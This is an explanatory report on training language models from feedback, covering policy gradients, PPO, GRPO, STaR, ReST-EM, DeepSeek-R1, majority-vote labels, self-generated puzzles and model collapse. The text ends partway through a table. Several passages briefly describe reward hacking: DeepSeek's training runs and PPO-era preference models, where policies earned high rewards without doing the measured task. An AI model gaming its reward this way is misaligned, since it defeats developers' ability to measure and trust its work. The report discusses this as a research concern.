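# How language models improve from feedback over repeated rounds: tests, rewards, written criticism and self-generated data

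## What it means for a language model to improve from feedback

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. It produces an answer, a program or one side of a conversation by repeatedly drawing a token and adding it to the text. Most of the model's ability comes from training on text that people have written. It can also gain ability from feedback, when it attempts a task, something checks the attempt, and the result changes how the model handles the next attempt.

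In a coding task, for example, the model receives a description of a function and writes a program. One complete attempt is called a rollout. A checker then runs unit tests, which compare the program's outputs with known correct outputs, and returns a reward, such as 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. A procedure uses the reward to change the system, and another round begins. Researchers call the model in this loop a policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives a probability to each possible action. For a language model, the actions are tokens. The checker can also be an answer key, a proof checker, a simulated world, a person or a second model.

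The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the current recipe for reasoning models in similar terms: sample several answers to each of many questions, train the model toward the correct ones, and repeat with the same questions. The model also improves on questions outside the training set. When a program or an answer key determines the reward, this recipe is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

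The checker defines what counts as better. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and ranked the available signals from formal verifiers at the top to a model's unaided assessment of its own work at the bottom. They observe that demonstrated improvement follows that ranking. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) use "self-improvement" for loops that run without a person in each round, even if outside verifiers or teacher models take part. Improvement from feedback is broader because it also includes loops in which a person checks the work every round.

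### What changes between rounds

The update can change the model's weights, the text in its prompt, or the way the system picks tokens. The weights are the billions of numbers set during training. Reflexion changes only the prompt. After a failure, the model writes a note about what went wrong, and the note goes into the next prompt. Implicit language Q-learning changes how tokens are picked. It learns from a fixed dataset how promising each token is, then makes the more promising tokens more likely as the model writes.

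The other cases in this report all change the model's weights: the work on checked reasoning from STaR to DeepSeek-R1; training on programming puzzles the model creates; CodeRL, which uses unit-test results; GLAM, which trains a model while it acts in a text environment; SDPO and RLTF, which train on written feedback; and self-play on software and formal proofs.

How long a change lasts depends on where it is made. Chen and colleagues point out that a revised answer disappears with the episode, while edits to an agent's memory and instructions can accumulate indefinitely outside the model, and training persists in the weights. Anyone can read a note in a prompt and delete it, but a weight update is much harder to inspect and may shift the model's behavior on tasks unrelated to the feedback.

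### Why imitation alone falls short

Models first learn by next-token prediction. Given a text w₁, w₂, …, training lowers the loss

L = −Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁),

which is small when the model gave a high probability to each token that actually came next. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same loss to a smaller set of chosen examples, usually prompts with good responses, and counts only the response tokens. In both cases the model learns to reproduce a text that somebody supplied.

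This loss does not depend on whether a program runs. Suppose the reference solution for the Fibonacci numbers contains the line "if n < 2: return n", and the model writes "n < 3" instead. The two programs differ by one character, and the model's version still gives the right values for 0 and 1, but for 10 it returns 89 instead of 55. A correct solution that uses a loop would share far fewer tokens with the reference, and its correctness would not reduce the loss.

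In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) described this mismatch in an earlier generation of models, along with a second one called exposure bias. The model always continues from correct text during training, but in use it continues from its own output, so one early mistake can lead to contexts that its training never covered. The researchers had the model write whole outputs during training and rewarded it using the same score they would use to evaluate it, such as BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference. Models trained this way did better on summarization, translation and image captioning than the ones they had trained by imitation.

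They still started from a model that had learned by imitation, though. With a vocabulary of about 10,000 words and sentences of 10 to 30 words, there are at least 10⁴⁰ possible sequences, so a randomly initialized model would almost never produce a good one. Today's systems have the same limitation, because feedback can only reward successes that the model already reaches occasionally.

### The policy gradient

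A test result has no slope. Nudging a weight does not turn a failed test into one that fails slightly less, so ordinary training, which follows the slope of a loss, has nothing to follow. REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, gets around this by working with the probability of each attempt and treating its reward as a plain number. Write π(y) for the probability that the model produces attempt y, and R(y) for the attempt's reward. The average reward is J = Σ π(y) R(y). Since the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π,

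∇J = E[ R(y) ∇ log π(y) ],

where E is the average over attempts that the model itself samples. A handful of rollouts is therefore enough for an estimate. The term ∇ log π(y) is the direction in weight space that makes attempt y more likely, and the reward says how far to go.

Supervised fine-tuning would update the model in that same direction if y were a training example. With rewards of 1 and 0, plain REINFORCE therefore amounts to fine-tuning the model on its own successes and ignoring its failures. This makes imitation and reinforcement learning more similar than their terminology suggests.

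The estimate is noisy, however, because it rests on a few samples whose rewards jump between 0 and 1. The standard cure is a baseline b, an expected reward to subtract from the actual one:

∇J = E[ (R(y) − b) ∇ log π(y) ].

Subtracting b leaves the average update unchanged as long as b does not depend on the attempt. The extra term is b times the gradient of the sum of the probabilities, which is zero because that sum is always 1. The difference R − b is called the advantage, and it measures how much better the attempt did than expected. The update makes attempts that score above the baseline more likely and those that score below it less likely, so the model now also learns from failures.

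One way to get a baseline is to learn a value function V, which estimates the reward still to come from a given point in an attempt. Suppose a half-written program has an estimated 60% chance of passing its tests, and the next line lowers the estimate to 10%. The drop of 0.5 gives that line a negative advantage, whereas a single reward at the end would apply to the whole program. A learned model that scores attempts, or parts of them, in this way is called a critic.

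### Keeping the steps small: PPO and the KL penalty

Rollouts are expensive, so it is tempting to take several update steps on one batch. After the first step, though, the attempts come from a model that no longer quite exists, and further steps can go badly wrong. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced the fix known as PPO. It tracks the ratio ρ between a token's probability under the current model and its probability under the model that wrote it, and maximizes

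min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ),

where A is the advantage and ε is a small number such as 0.2. Say a token had probability 0.10 and a positive advantage. Updates raise the probability until it passes 0.12, and from there the token stops pushing. With a negative advantage the push stops below 0.08.

Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale where a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, while training without any restraint averaged −0.39, worse than random. This contrast does not carry over directly to language models. Lambert notes that many language-model runs take only one step per batch, so the ratio is still 1 and the clip never takes effect.

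PPO limits how much a model changes at each step, but many small steps can still add up to a large change. The KL penalty discourages this by subtracting from the objective β times the KL divergence between the current model and a frozen copy from before the training. KL divergence measures how differently two models assign probability, and a larger β keeps the current model closer to the copy. The penalty was standard when a learned model of human preferences supplied the reward, because a policy that changes enough can produce text that the preference model wrongly scores highly. Lambert reports that many RLVR implementations now turn the penalty off.

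### GRPO: comparing attempts at the same task

For a language model, PPO's value function is usually a second network about as large as the first. It costs memory, and it is hard to train when the only reward arrives at the last token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, replaced it with a simple average. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, samples a group of attempts at one question and uses the group's mean reward as the baseline. In its simplest form,

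advantage = reward − mean reward of the group.

Suppose four attempts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Subtracting the mean of 0.25 gives the correct attempt an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so even the correct steps in a wrong answer get −0.25. If all four attempts fail or all four succeed, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

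The original method also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes the numbers considerably:

| Correct attempts out of 4 | Reward minus mean: correct / wrong | After the division: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no correct attempt / 0 | no signal |
| 1 | 0.75 / −0.25 | 1.73 / −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.50 / −0.50 | 1.00 / −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.25 / −0.75 | 0.58 / −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 / no wrong attempt | no signal |

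The division gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves it out for that reason. Lambert notes that a question with one success in many attempts may be just the one worth learning from, so it is unclear whether the division should be left out. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculated that across 215,608 math problems with recorded solve rates, the division raises the share of the training signal that goes to problems at the extremes of difficulty from 13.9% to 24.7%. In their simulation, GRPO made progress on the hardest items where Dr. GRPO stalled, but the simulation used 6,000 one-parameter stand-ins for questions and no language model.

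The original formula also has a less obvious problem. It averages over the tokens in each answer before averaging over answers, so each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens is penalized a tenth as much as each token in a wrong answer of 100 tokens. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that this may account for part of the growth in answer length that DeepSeek saw during training.

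A group of attempts gives no signal when all of them are right or all are wrong, and such groups are common. If the model solves a question with probability p, this happens to a group of G attempts with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, which is about 66% for p = 0.05 and G = 8. Over the whole math collection, Bay and Yearick put the figure at 44% for groups of eight, so nearly half of the groups would use computing time without providing a signal. One response is to sample more; *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 attempts per question. Another is to filter out the uniform groups, as *DAPO* (2025), a modified GRPO, does.

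### Measuring success over several attempts

Researchers often report results as pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving a problem within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p = 0.25, that chance is 25% with one attempt and 68% with four.

Two models with the same pass@1 can differ greatly. If one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves each problem half of the time, both have a pass@1 of 50%. With ten attempts per problem, the first still solves 50%, while the second solves 99.9%. GRPO could teach the first model nothing, because all attempts in a group would get the same reward, but the second would get a signal from more than 99% of its groups of eight. Comparing pass@1 with pass@k also helps to tell whether training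 made a model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, or enabled it to solve new ones.

### Online and offline learning

REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO are online methods, meaning that each round uses new attempts by the current model or a very recent version of it. An offline method learns from a fixed dataset collected earlier, perhaps from people or other models. Offline learning takes less compute and is easier to repeat because it doesn't require generating and checking attempts during training. Its weakness resembles exposure bias, in that the data show the mistakes of whoever produced them, and the model in training may make different ones. Researchers have compared the two approaches directly for learning from human preferences, and Lambert finds that online methods do slightly better in several reports.

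A reasoning model may write 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per answer, and making every processor wait for the slowest answer leaves most of the hardware idle. Large systems therefore generate answers and train at the same time, and they accept training on answers from a version of the model that is a few updates old.

The best-known demonstration of online learning is AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. It started from the rules of chess, shogi and Go, played against itself, and trained on the results until it beat the strongest existing programs. Self-play gave it an opponent of its own strength at every stage, and the rules determined without error who had won. Language tasks rarely have either advantage. A person or a model has to supply problems of suitable difficulty, and a test suite or answer key can have gaps. These gaps allow reward hacking, in which an attempt earns a high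 reward without doing what the reward should measure.

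## Training on reasoning that reached the right answer: from STaR to DeepSeek-R1

Language models answer many questions better when they write out intermediate steps first. Teaching a model to do so used to require people to write those steps for thousands of examples, although datasets with only questions and final answers were plentiful. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method in which the model writes its own reasoning and is trained on the reasoning that reaches the known answer.

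### The STaR loop

STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, needs a pretrained model, a set of questions with answers, and about ten worked examples to put in the prompt. One round has five steps:

1. The model attempts every question once, writing its reasoning and then an answer.
2. A program keeps the attempts whose answer matches the known one.
3. For each failed question, the program adds the correct answer to the prompt as a hint, and the model tries again. If the new reasoning reaches the correct answer, the program stores it without the hint, as though the model had found it unaided.
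4. The researchers fine-tune the original pretrained model on all the stored reasoning.
5. The resulting model makes the attempts in the next round.

The loop stops when accuracy levels off. Restarting from the original weights each round limits overfitting. Without the hints, the model trains only on questions it can already answer, so it stops improving once it no longer solves new ones.

Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They tested it on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

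| System | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J with worked examples in the prompt | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| GPT-J fine-tuned on answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, GPT-J trained with STaR nearly matched a fine-tuned GPT-3, which scored 73.0% and was 30 times larger. Hints mattered less on GSM8K, where they yielded usable reasoning for only 0.5% of the training problems. The third test was adding numbers of up to five digits. GPT-J initially got less than 1% of two-digit problems right. One round with hints raised that to 32%, and after 16 rounds accuracy across all lengths was 89.5%. A model trained on 10,000 sums without the written-out steps reached 76.3%.

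The filter checks only the final answer, so a lucky guess passes even when the reasoning is wrong. On a five-option question, a random guess is right a fifth of the time. Zelikman and colleagues tried sampling more randomly to collect more successes, but more attempts then reached the right answer through bad reasoning, and on arithmetic the written steps became nonsense. The loop also requires a model with some initial skill. GPT-2, which is older and smaller, could not get started even on addition.

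### Why the filter is a policy gradient

REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 amounts to fine-tuning a model on its own successes, and STaR's filter approximates this. If the reasoning z and the answer a count as one rollout, and a\* is the known answer, the policy gradient summed over questions x is

∇J = Σₓ E[ 1(a = a\*) ∇ log π(z, a | x) ],

where the reward 1(a = a\*) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so failed attempts drop out. STaR departs from the exact formula by always taking the most probable token instead of sampling, and by making many updates on one batch. The hinted solutions are a further departure, since they come from a model that has seen the answer.

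Deleting failures loses information. Suppose a model attempts an equation ten times, succeeding once, making the same sign error six times and failing in three unrelated ways. The filter keeps only the successful attempt, so the model learns nothing from the sign error. If training instead used all ten attempts, with the average reward of 0.1 as a baseline, the success would get an advantage of 0.9 and each failure −0.1. The six sign errors would have a combined advantage of −0.6, which would push the model away from that mistake.

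V-STaR, a later variant, uses the incorrect solutions to train a second model to tell right solutions from wrong ones. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, reports that this improved Llama 2 models' results on math and code benchmarks by 4% to 17%.

### ReST-EM: more samples and no hints

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, tried a similar loop, called ReST-EM, on Google's larger PaLM 2 models. They left out the hints because, in early trials, hinted solutions often combined a correct answer with incorrect reasoning. Instead, they sampled more attempts to get solutions to hard problems, with 32 per problem on MATH (competition problems) and 64 on APPS (programming tasks). They kept at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the training data.

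"EM" stands for expectation-maximization, a statistical method that alternates between estimating a target distribution and fitting the model to it. In ReST-EM the target is

q(y) ∝ R(y) π(y),

the model's own distribution with the wrong attempts removed. For example, if a model solves a problem by algebra in 6% of its attempts and by geometry in 2%, the target gives algebra 75% and geometry 25%. The ratio between the two methods stays at three to one. A finite sample is less faithful, however. In 32 attempts the geometric solution has a 52% chance of never appearing, and then the next model gets no example of it.

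Test accuracy on MATH rose by 5.94 percentage points for the smaller PaLM 2-S and 6.34 for PaLM 2-L. On APPS the gains were 5.6 and 6.4 points. Training on the model's own solutions also beat training on human-written ones, even when Singh and colleagues used only one solution per question in both cases. They suspect that the model's own solutions work better because they are closer to what it would normally write.

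More rounds helped only up to a point. On MATH, three rounds reached 41.9%, compared with 40.3% for a single round with three times as many samples. On APPS, which has fewer than a third as many training problems, test accuracy fell in the second round while training accuracy kept rising. The trained PaLM 2-L had a higher pass@k than the base model at every k tested, which matters for the later dispute about what such training does.

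### DeepSeek-R1-Zero: reinforcement learning from the base model

STaR and ReST-EM collect a large batch of attempts, train, and start over from the original weights. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model, R1-Zero, that learns continuously from recent attempts, including its failures. DeepSeek started with its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and skipped supervised fine-tuning because it thought human examples might restrict the kinds of reasoning the model would try.

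The reward has two equally weighted parts. The accuracy part depends on whether a math answer matches the key or a program passes its test cases. The format part requires the model to separate its reasoning from its answer. The reward doesn't depend on how the model reasons. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training.

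DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO, using 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per update step, or about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. On AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, the model's average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer among 16 attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%. Both 77.9% and 86.7% exceed the average human competitor's score.

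R1-Zero's answers grew much longer during training. The model increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches, and at one stage its use of the word "wait" rose abruptly. Some of the improvement came from allowing longer answers. Accuracy and length both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned on thousands of readable examples and added a reward for staying in one language, which slightly reduced performance. After a round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek sampled solutions, discarded the bad ones and fine-tuned on the rest together with other data, so the process includes STaR's filtering step as one of several stages. A second round of reinforcement learning also used learned models of human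 preferences, but only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking.

### When there is no answer key

This kind of training needs an answer key, so it is limited to questions that somebody has already answered. Essays and advice have no such key. The model can provide its own reward instead, although Chen and colleagues rank unaided self-assessment as the weakest signal.

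In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B write several responses to each prompt and then score them. They used the scores to pair better responses with worse ones for direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other. After three rounds, the model outperformed Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard for following instructions. But AlpacaEval's judge is also a language model, so the result shows only that a model rated the responses as better. The trained model also became better at judging responses. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that existing self-rewarding methods do poorly in mathematics.

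*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyzes a simplified version of self-rewarding training, in which the reward for a response is its log-probability under the current model. Training then favors responses the model already gives high probability, even when they are wrong. If a model gives Sydney 60% probability as the capital of Australia, training would push it further toward that wrong answer. This reward can improve a model only where likely responses tend to be good ones.

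#### Majority votes as labels

For math questions, the model's most common answer can also replace the answer key. It is often correct, because wrong answers can differ from one another while right answers agree. In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 attempts per question to find the most common answer. They then trained the model on 32 of those attempts with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for matching that answer and 0 for any other.

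TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%. The model's average over four benchmarks rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. The model trained on the test questions without their answers, so these figures measure adaptation to a known set of questions, though training on one benchmark also improved results on others. On MATH-500, a 500-problem test set from MATH, TTRL scored close to what training with the true answers achieved.

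Some of the gain probably comes from presenting answers better. Before training, a smaller Qwen model in the same study scored 25.9% on the easiest MATH-500 problems and 22.3% on the hardest, so difficulty can hardly have been its main obstacle. After training on each level separately, it scored 71.2% and 39.2%, and its answers were far shorter. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, reported that the untrained 7B model scored 64.5% on MATH-500 when they counted any boxed answer that matched the key, compared with the 46.7% reported by Zuo and colleagues.

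The vote was right on only 37% of AIME questions at the start, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to what they call lucky hits. Suppose the correct answer is 12, two of ten attempts give 15, and the other eight give eight different wrong numbers. The vote picks 15, but the other eight attempts correctly get a reward of 0, so 80% of the rewards are right. Even so, training on this question reinforces only a wrong answer, because after GRPO subtracts the mean reward of 0.2, the two attempts at 15 have an advantage of 0.8 and all the others have −0.2.

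*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer can earn rewards and gain a larger share of the vote in later rounds. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates errors caused by bad luck in a small sample from cases where the model's most common answer is wrong. More sampling helps only with the first kind. If a model gives the right answer 45% of the time and one wrong answer 40%, a larger sample makes the right answer more likely to win the vote, but if those percentages are reversed, it makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

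One remedy is to check answers with an outside tool before the vote decides the reward. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes another, which is to reward agreement only when the majority is strong and otherwise train against answers that look wrong. It also matters when training stops. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero, a self-play system with majority-vote labels, for 15 rounds, and its accuracy peaked in the fourth.

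### New ability or greater reliability?

A rise from 15.6% to 77.9% on a competition could reflect a new ability, but the base model might also have solved the same problems if given more attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) investigated this possibility in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. On math, code and visual reasoning, they compared base or instruction-tuned models with versions trained with RLVR.

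The RLVR models solved more problems on a single attempt, but the starting models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the math benchmark Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RLVR-trained version by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. This pattern supports the "sharpening" account, in which training concentrates probability on solutions that the model could already produce.

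With enough attempts, a model might guess the right number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the GSM8K problems that each model rarely solved. The base model had at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Programs are much harder to guess, and the coding results followed the same pattern. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though this check covered only two problems.

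Distillation, in contrast, did expand what a model could solve. A model trained on solutions by the stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model consistently across the range of k, which shows that the measure can detect such an expansion. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR, as practiced then, stayed within the limits of the base model. They left open whether much more training would change that.

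#### How training can lose solutions

Sharpening alone does not necessarily make any problem unsolvable, but training on small groups of attempts can. Suppose a base model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts. It has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, but only an 8% chance in a training group of eight. Updates on other problems change the same weights, and if they lower the success rate from 1% to 0.1%, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts drops to 23%, while pass@1 hardly changes.

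Chen, Zheng and colleagues observed this trade-off in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks barely rose, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model therefore solved fewer problems when given 256 attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly concludes, from an experiment with 3,000 prompts and three training runs, that sharpening is safest where correct answers are already common and puts rarely solved problems at risk. Its remedy is to keep the model close to its original distribution on those problems.

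A model can also learn to solve new problems while the total it can solve falls. Chen, Zheng and colleagues tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary RLVR, but the model stopped solving a larger number of others that the base model had solved. A few of the gains could be luck, since the base model may still have a small chance of solving a problem it failed 256 times. When the researchers trained only on problems where all eight attempts in a group failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Every attempt in such a group gets a negative reward, so the model learns entirely from its failures, which is close to the reverse of STaR.

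Their full method, which concentrates training on unsolved and rarely solved problems, reached a pass@256 of 63.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 53.3% for the base model and 46.7% for GRPO. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the gain over the base model amounts to three problems. On the other three benchmarks, the method was within half a point of the base model at 256 attempts. Its single-attempt accuracy was somewhat lower than GRPO's on all four. This is good evidence that RLVR can avoid shrinking the range of problems a 7-billion-parameter model can solve, but weaker evidence that it can expand that range by much.

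#### Longer training and combined skills

ProRL, a 2025 project at Nvidia, challenged the sharpening account with prolonged training. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, presents this side's argument that reinforcement learning can find and reinforce genuinely new solutions, given unfamiliar tasks and enough time. The survey calls the dispute unresolved. It suggests that training sharpens existing behavior on tasks where the base model already succeeds and may produce new behavior on tasks near the limit of its ability.

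*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes a mechanism that would reconcile much of the evidence. It argues that RLVR improves simple steps the model can already perform, and that these steps combine into solutions absent from the base model. This is plausible because a model that can perform every step may still almost never complete the whole solution. Suppose a problem takes 20 independent steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. It would solve the whole problem about once in 27,000 attempts, and would have about a 1% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95%, a single attempt succeeds 36% of the time.

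Similarly, a solution's nonzero probability under the base model is weak evidence that the model could already solve the problem, because a language model gives almost any text some probability. A better test is whether it was practical to run enough attempts to find the solution, with a checker to recognize it. Sharpening that saves thousands of attempts can therefore be as useful to a user as a new skill.

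Results from small models are hard to classify as sharpening or new ability. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2-1B through 13 checkpoints on GSM8K. Its pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and its pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, whereas pass@256 fell in Yue and colleagues' experiments. Bangera and Gupta still favor sharpening, because simple classifiers trained to detect reasoning mistakes from the model's internal activity worked about equally well at every checkpoint. This suggests that its internal representation of mistakes had not improved. However, the base model already solved 94.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, which left little room for new ability to show.

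## A model that writes and solves its own programming puzzles

STaR and its successors learn from questions written by others. In *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better*, Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai (2022) had a language model write the problems as well, solve them, and train on the solutions that worked. This requires a way to check answers to new problems. A computer cannot run an English description to check an answer, and a model that writes its own unit tests may get them wrong. The researchers therefore chose a format in which each problem is a program that checks answers.

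### Puzzles that check their own answers

A programming puzzle is a Python function f, and the task is to find an input that makes it return True. For example:

```
def f(s: str):
    return len(s) == 6 and s == s[::-1] and s.count("a") == 4
```

This puzzle asks for a six-character string that reads the same backwards and contains exactly four a's. Both "aabbaa" and "baaaab" are solutions, and running f confirms either one without a reference answer.

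The solver gives its answer as a second function, g, that computes it, so that f(g()) is True. This helps when the answer is too long to write out. For example, Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, produced a puzzle that asks for a palindrome with exactly 4,600 copies of each of three words, and solved it with a two-line program. The format covers any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, from simple string manipulation to factoring the huge numbers used in cryptography. It does not suit tasks with no precise test of success, such as making a program easy to read.

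### The four steps

The loop starts from P3, a public collection with 155 puzzles for training and 228 for testing. It uses the training puzzles but not their solutions. Each round has four steps:

1. The model proposes puzzles. Its prompt is a random series of training puzzles, which it continues with new ones.
2. The model proposes solutions. It sees five worked examples and makes 128 attempts at each new puzzle.
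3. A Python interpreter runs every attempt, with a time limit of one second. A program keeps up to eight correct solutions per puzzle, choosing the shortest.
4. The researchers fine-tune the model on the remaining pairs of puzzles and solutions.

Between the first two steps, a program removes duplicates, invalid code and puzzles with trivial answers. To find these, it tries a list of stock answers, such as every integer from −10 to 100 or short strings like "cat". It also rejects every puzzle with a true-or-false answer, since two guesses would solve it. These filters remove about half of the proposals. An easy puzzle can still pass if its answer is hard to guess. In one puzzle that Codex wrote, the solver must find a number c such that c + 50000 equals 174653, which takes a single subtraction.

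Haluptzok and colleagues ran the loop on three open GPT-Neo models with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. The first round was slow because the models produced many invalid pairs, so the researchers stopped it at 25,000 pairs per model. Fine-tuning on those pairs made the models much more productive, and each generated 1 million pairs in the second round. Codex also generated 1 million pairs in a single round. The researchers could not fine-tune Codex, so they used its data only to train the GPT-Neo models.

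### What the model learned, and from whom

The table shows the 2.7-billion-parameter model's pass@100 on the test puzzles after one pass through each dataset.

| Training data | Solutions | Checked by running | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 7.5% |
| Human-written puzzles | 635 | yes | 10.5% |
| Puzzles from the 125M model | 1 million | yes | 15.4% |
| Puzzles from the 1.3B model | 1 million | yes | 18.9% |
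| Its own puzzles | 1 million | yes | 20.6% |
| Puzzles from Codex | 1 million | no | 21.5% |
| Puzzles from Codex | 1 million | yes | 38.2% |

After training on its own puzzles, the model solved 47 test puzzles, up from about 17. Training on the human-written puzzles helped less, but this is weak evidence about their quality because the dataset had only 635 solutions, written by Codex, to 95 of the training puzzles.

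The two Codex rows separate two sources of improvement. Unchecked Codex data raised the score by 14 points, even though many of the solutions were wrong. This gain came from distillation from a stronger model and practice in the puzzle format. Checking the solutions added another 16.7 points with the same number of pairs. The model's own checked data did almost as well as the unchecked Codex data, so in this experiment checking solutions with an interpreter helped about as much as having a far stronger model generate the data.

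However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of correct solutions, because checking also removes every puzzle that Codex failed to solve, including any that have no solution. Haluptzok and colleagues also made this comparison only for Codex. It is therefore unclear how much of the model's gain from its own data came from checking and how much from a million examples of the format. One clue is that data from the 125M model doubled the score of a model more than 20 times larger, which can hardly have been imitating a more skilled model.

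### Why the researchers stopped after two rounds

The second round used 40 times as much data as the first but improved the results only modestly. Haluptzok and colleagues judged that a third round would not be worth the resources and thought performance might have plateaued.

The design of the loop makes a plateau likely, because a puzzle enters the training data only if the model can already solve it. With 128 attempts per puzzle, one that the model solves on 1% of attempts has a 72% chance of being included, but at 0.1% the chance is only 12%. Checked puzzles were indeed shorter than unchecked ones. The loop also doesn't reward the model for proposing puzzles at the edge of its ability, as Absolute Zero and other later systems train a proposer to do.

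The puzzles also covered less ground than human ones. The researchers sorted 10,000 puzzles from each model into eight clusters, which they had derived from P3, and calculated the entropy

H = Σ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of puzzles in cluster i. An even spread over all eight gives 3 bits. P3 itself scored 2.85, Codex 2.69, the 2.7B model 2.60 and the 125M model 2.28. The last figure is equivalent to an even spread over about five clusters, and 40% of the small model's puzzles fell into just one. The greater variety of puzzles from larger models may be one reason why their data taught more.

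The interpreter cannot correct this narrowing because it checks only whether a solution fits its puzzle. It also accepts puzzles that make little sense. One confuses the perimeter of a triangle with its side and refers to variables that do not exist, yet still has a valid answer.

### Model collapse

Training a model on its own output can also make it worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) describe a process they call model collapse, in which each generation of a model learns from the previous one's text. Rare kinds of text disappear first, and later generations converge on a narrow range of output that barely resembles the original data.

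Random sampling is enough to start the process. If one sample happens to contain no text of a certain kind, the next model has no example of it to learn from, and that kind of text is unlikely to return. The same is true of the rarer solutions in ReST-EM.

Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this with OPT-125m, a small language model, and Wikipedia articles. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. Fine-tuning on the articles cut perplexity from 115 to 34, but it rose again in the generations of the model trained on generated text. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

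#### What checking changes

Nobody checked the generated text in that experiment. In *Escaping Collapse*, Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of checking by training Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on its own answers for five rounds, with and without a filter for correctness. They used word problems from GSM8K and short Python tasks from MBPP.

| Training | GSM8K | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
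| None | 21.9% | 27.4% |
| Five rounds on all of its own answers | 15.3% | 19.4% |
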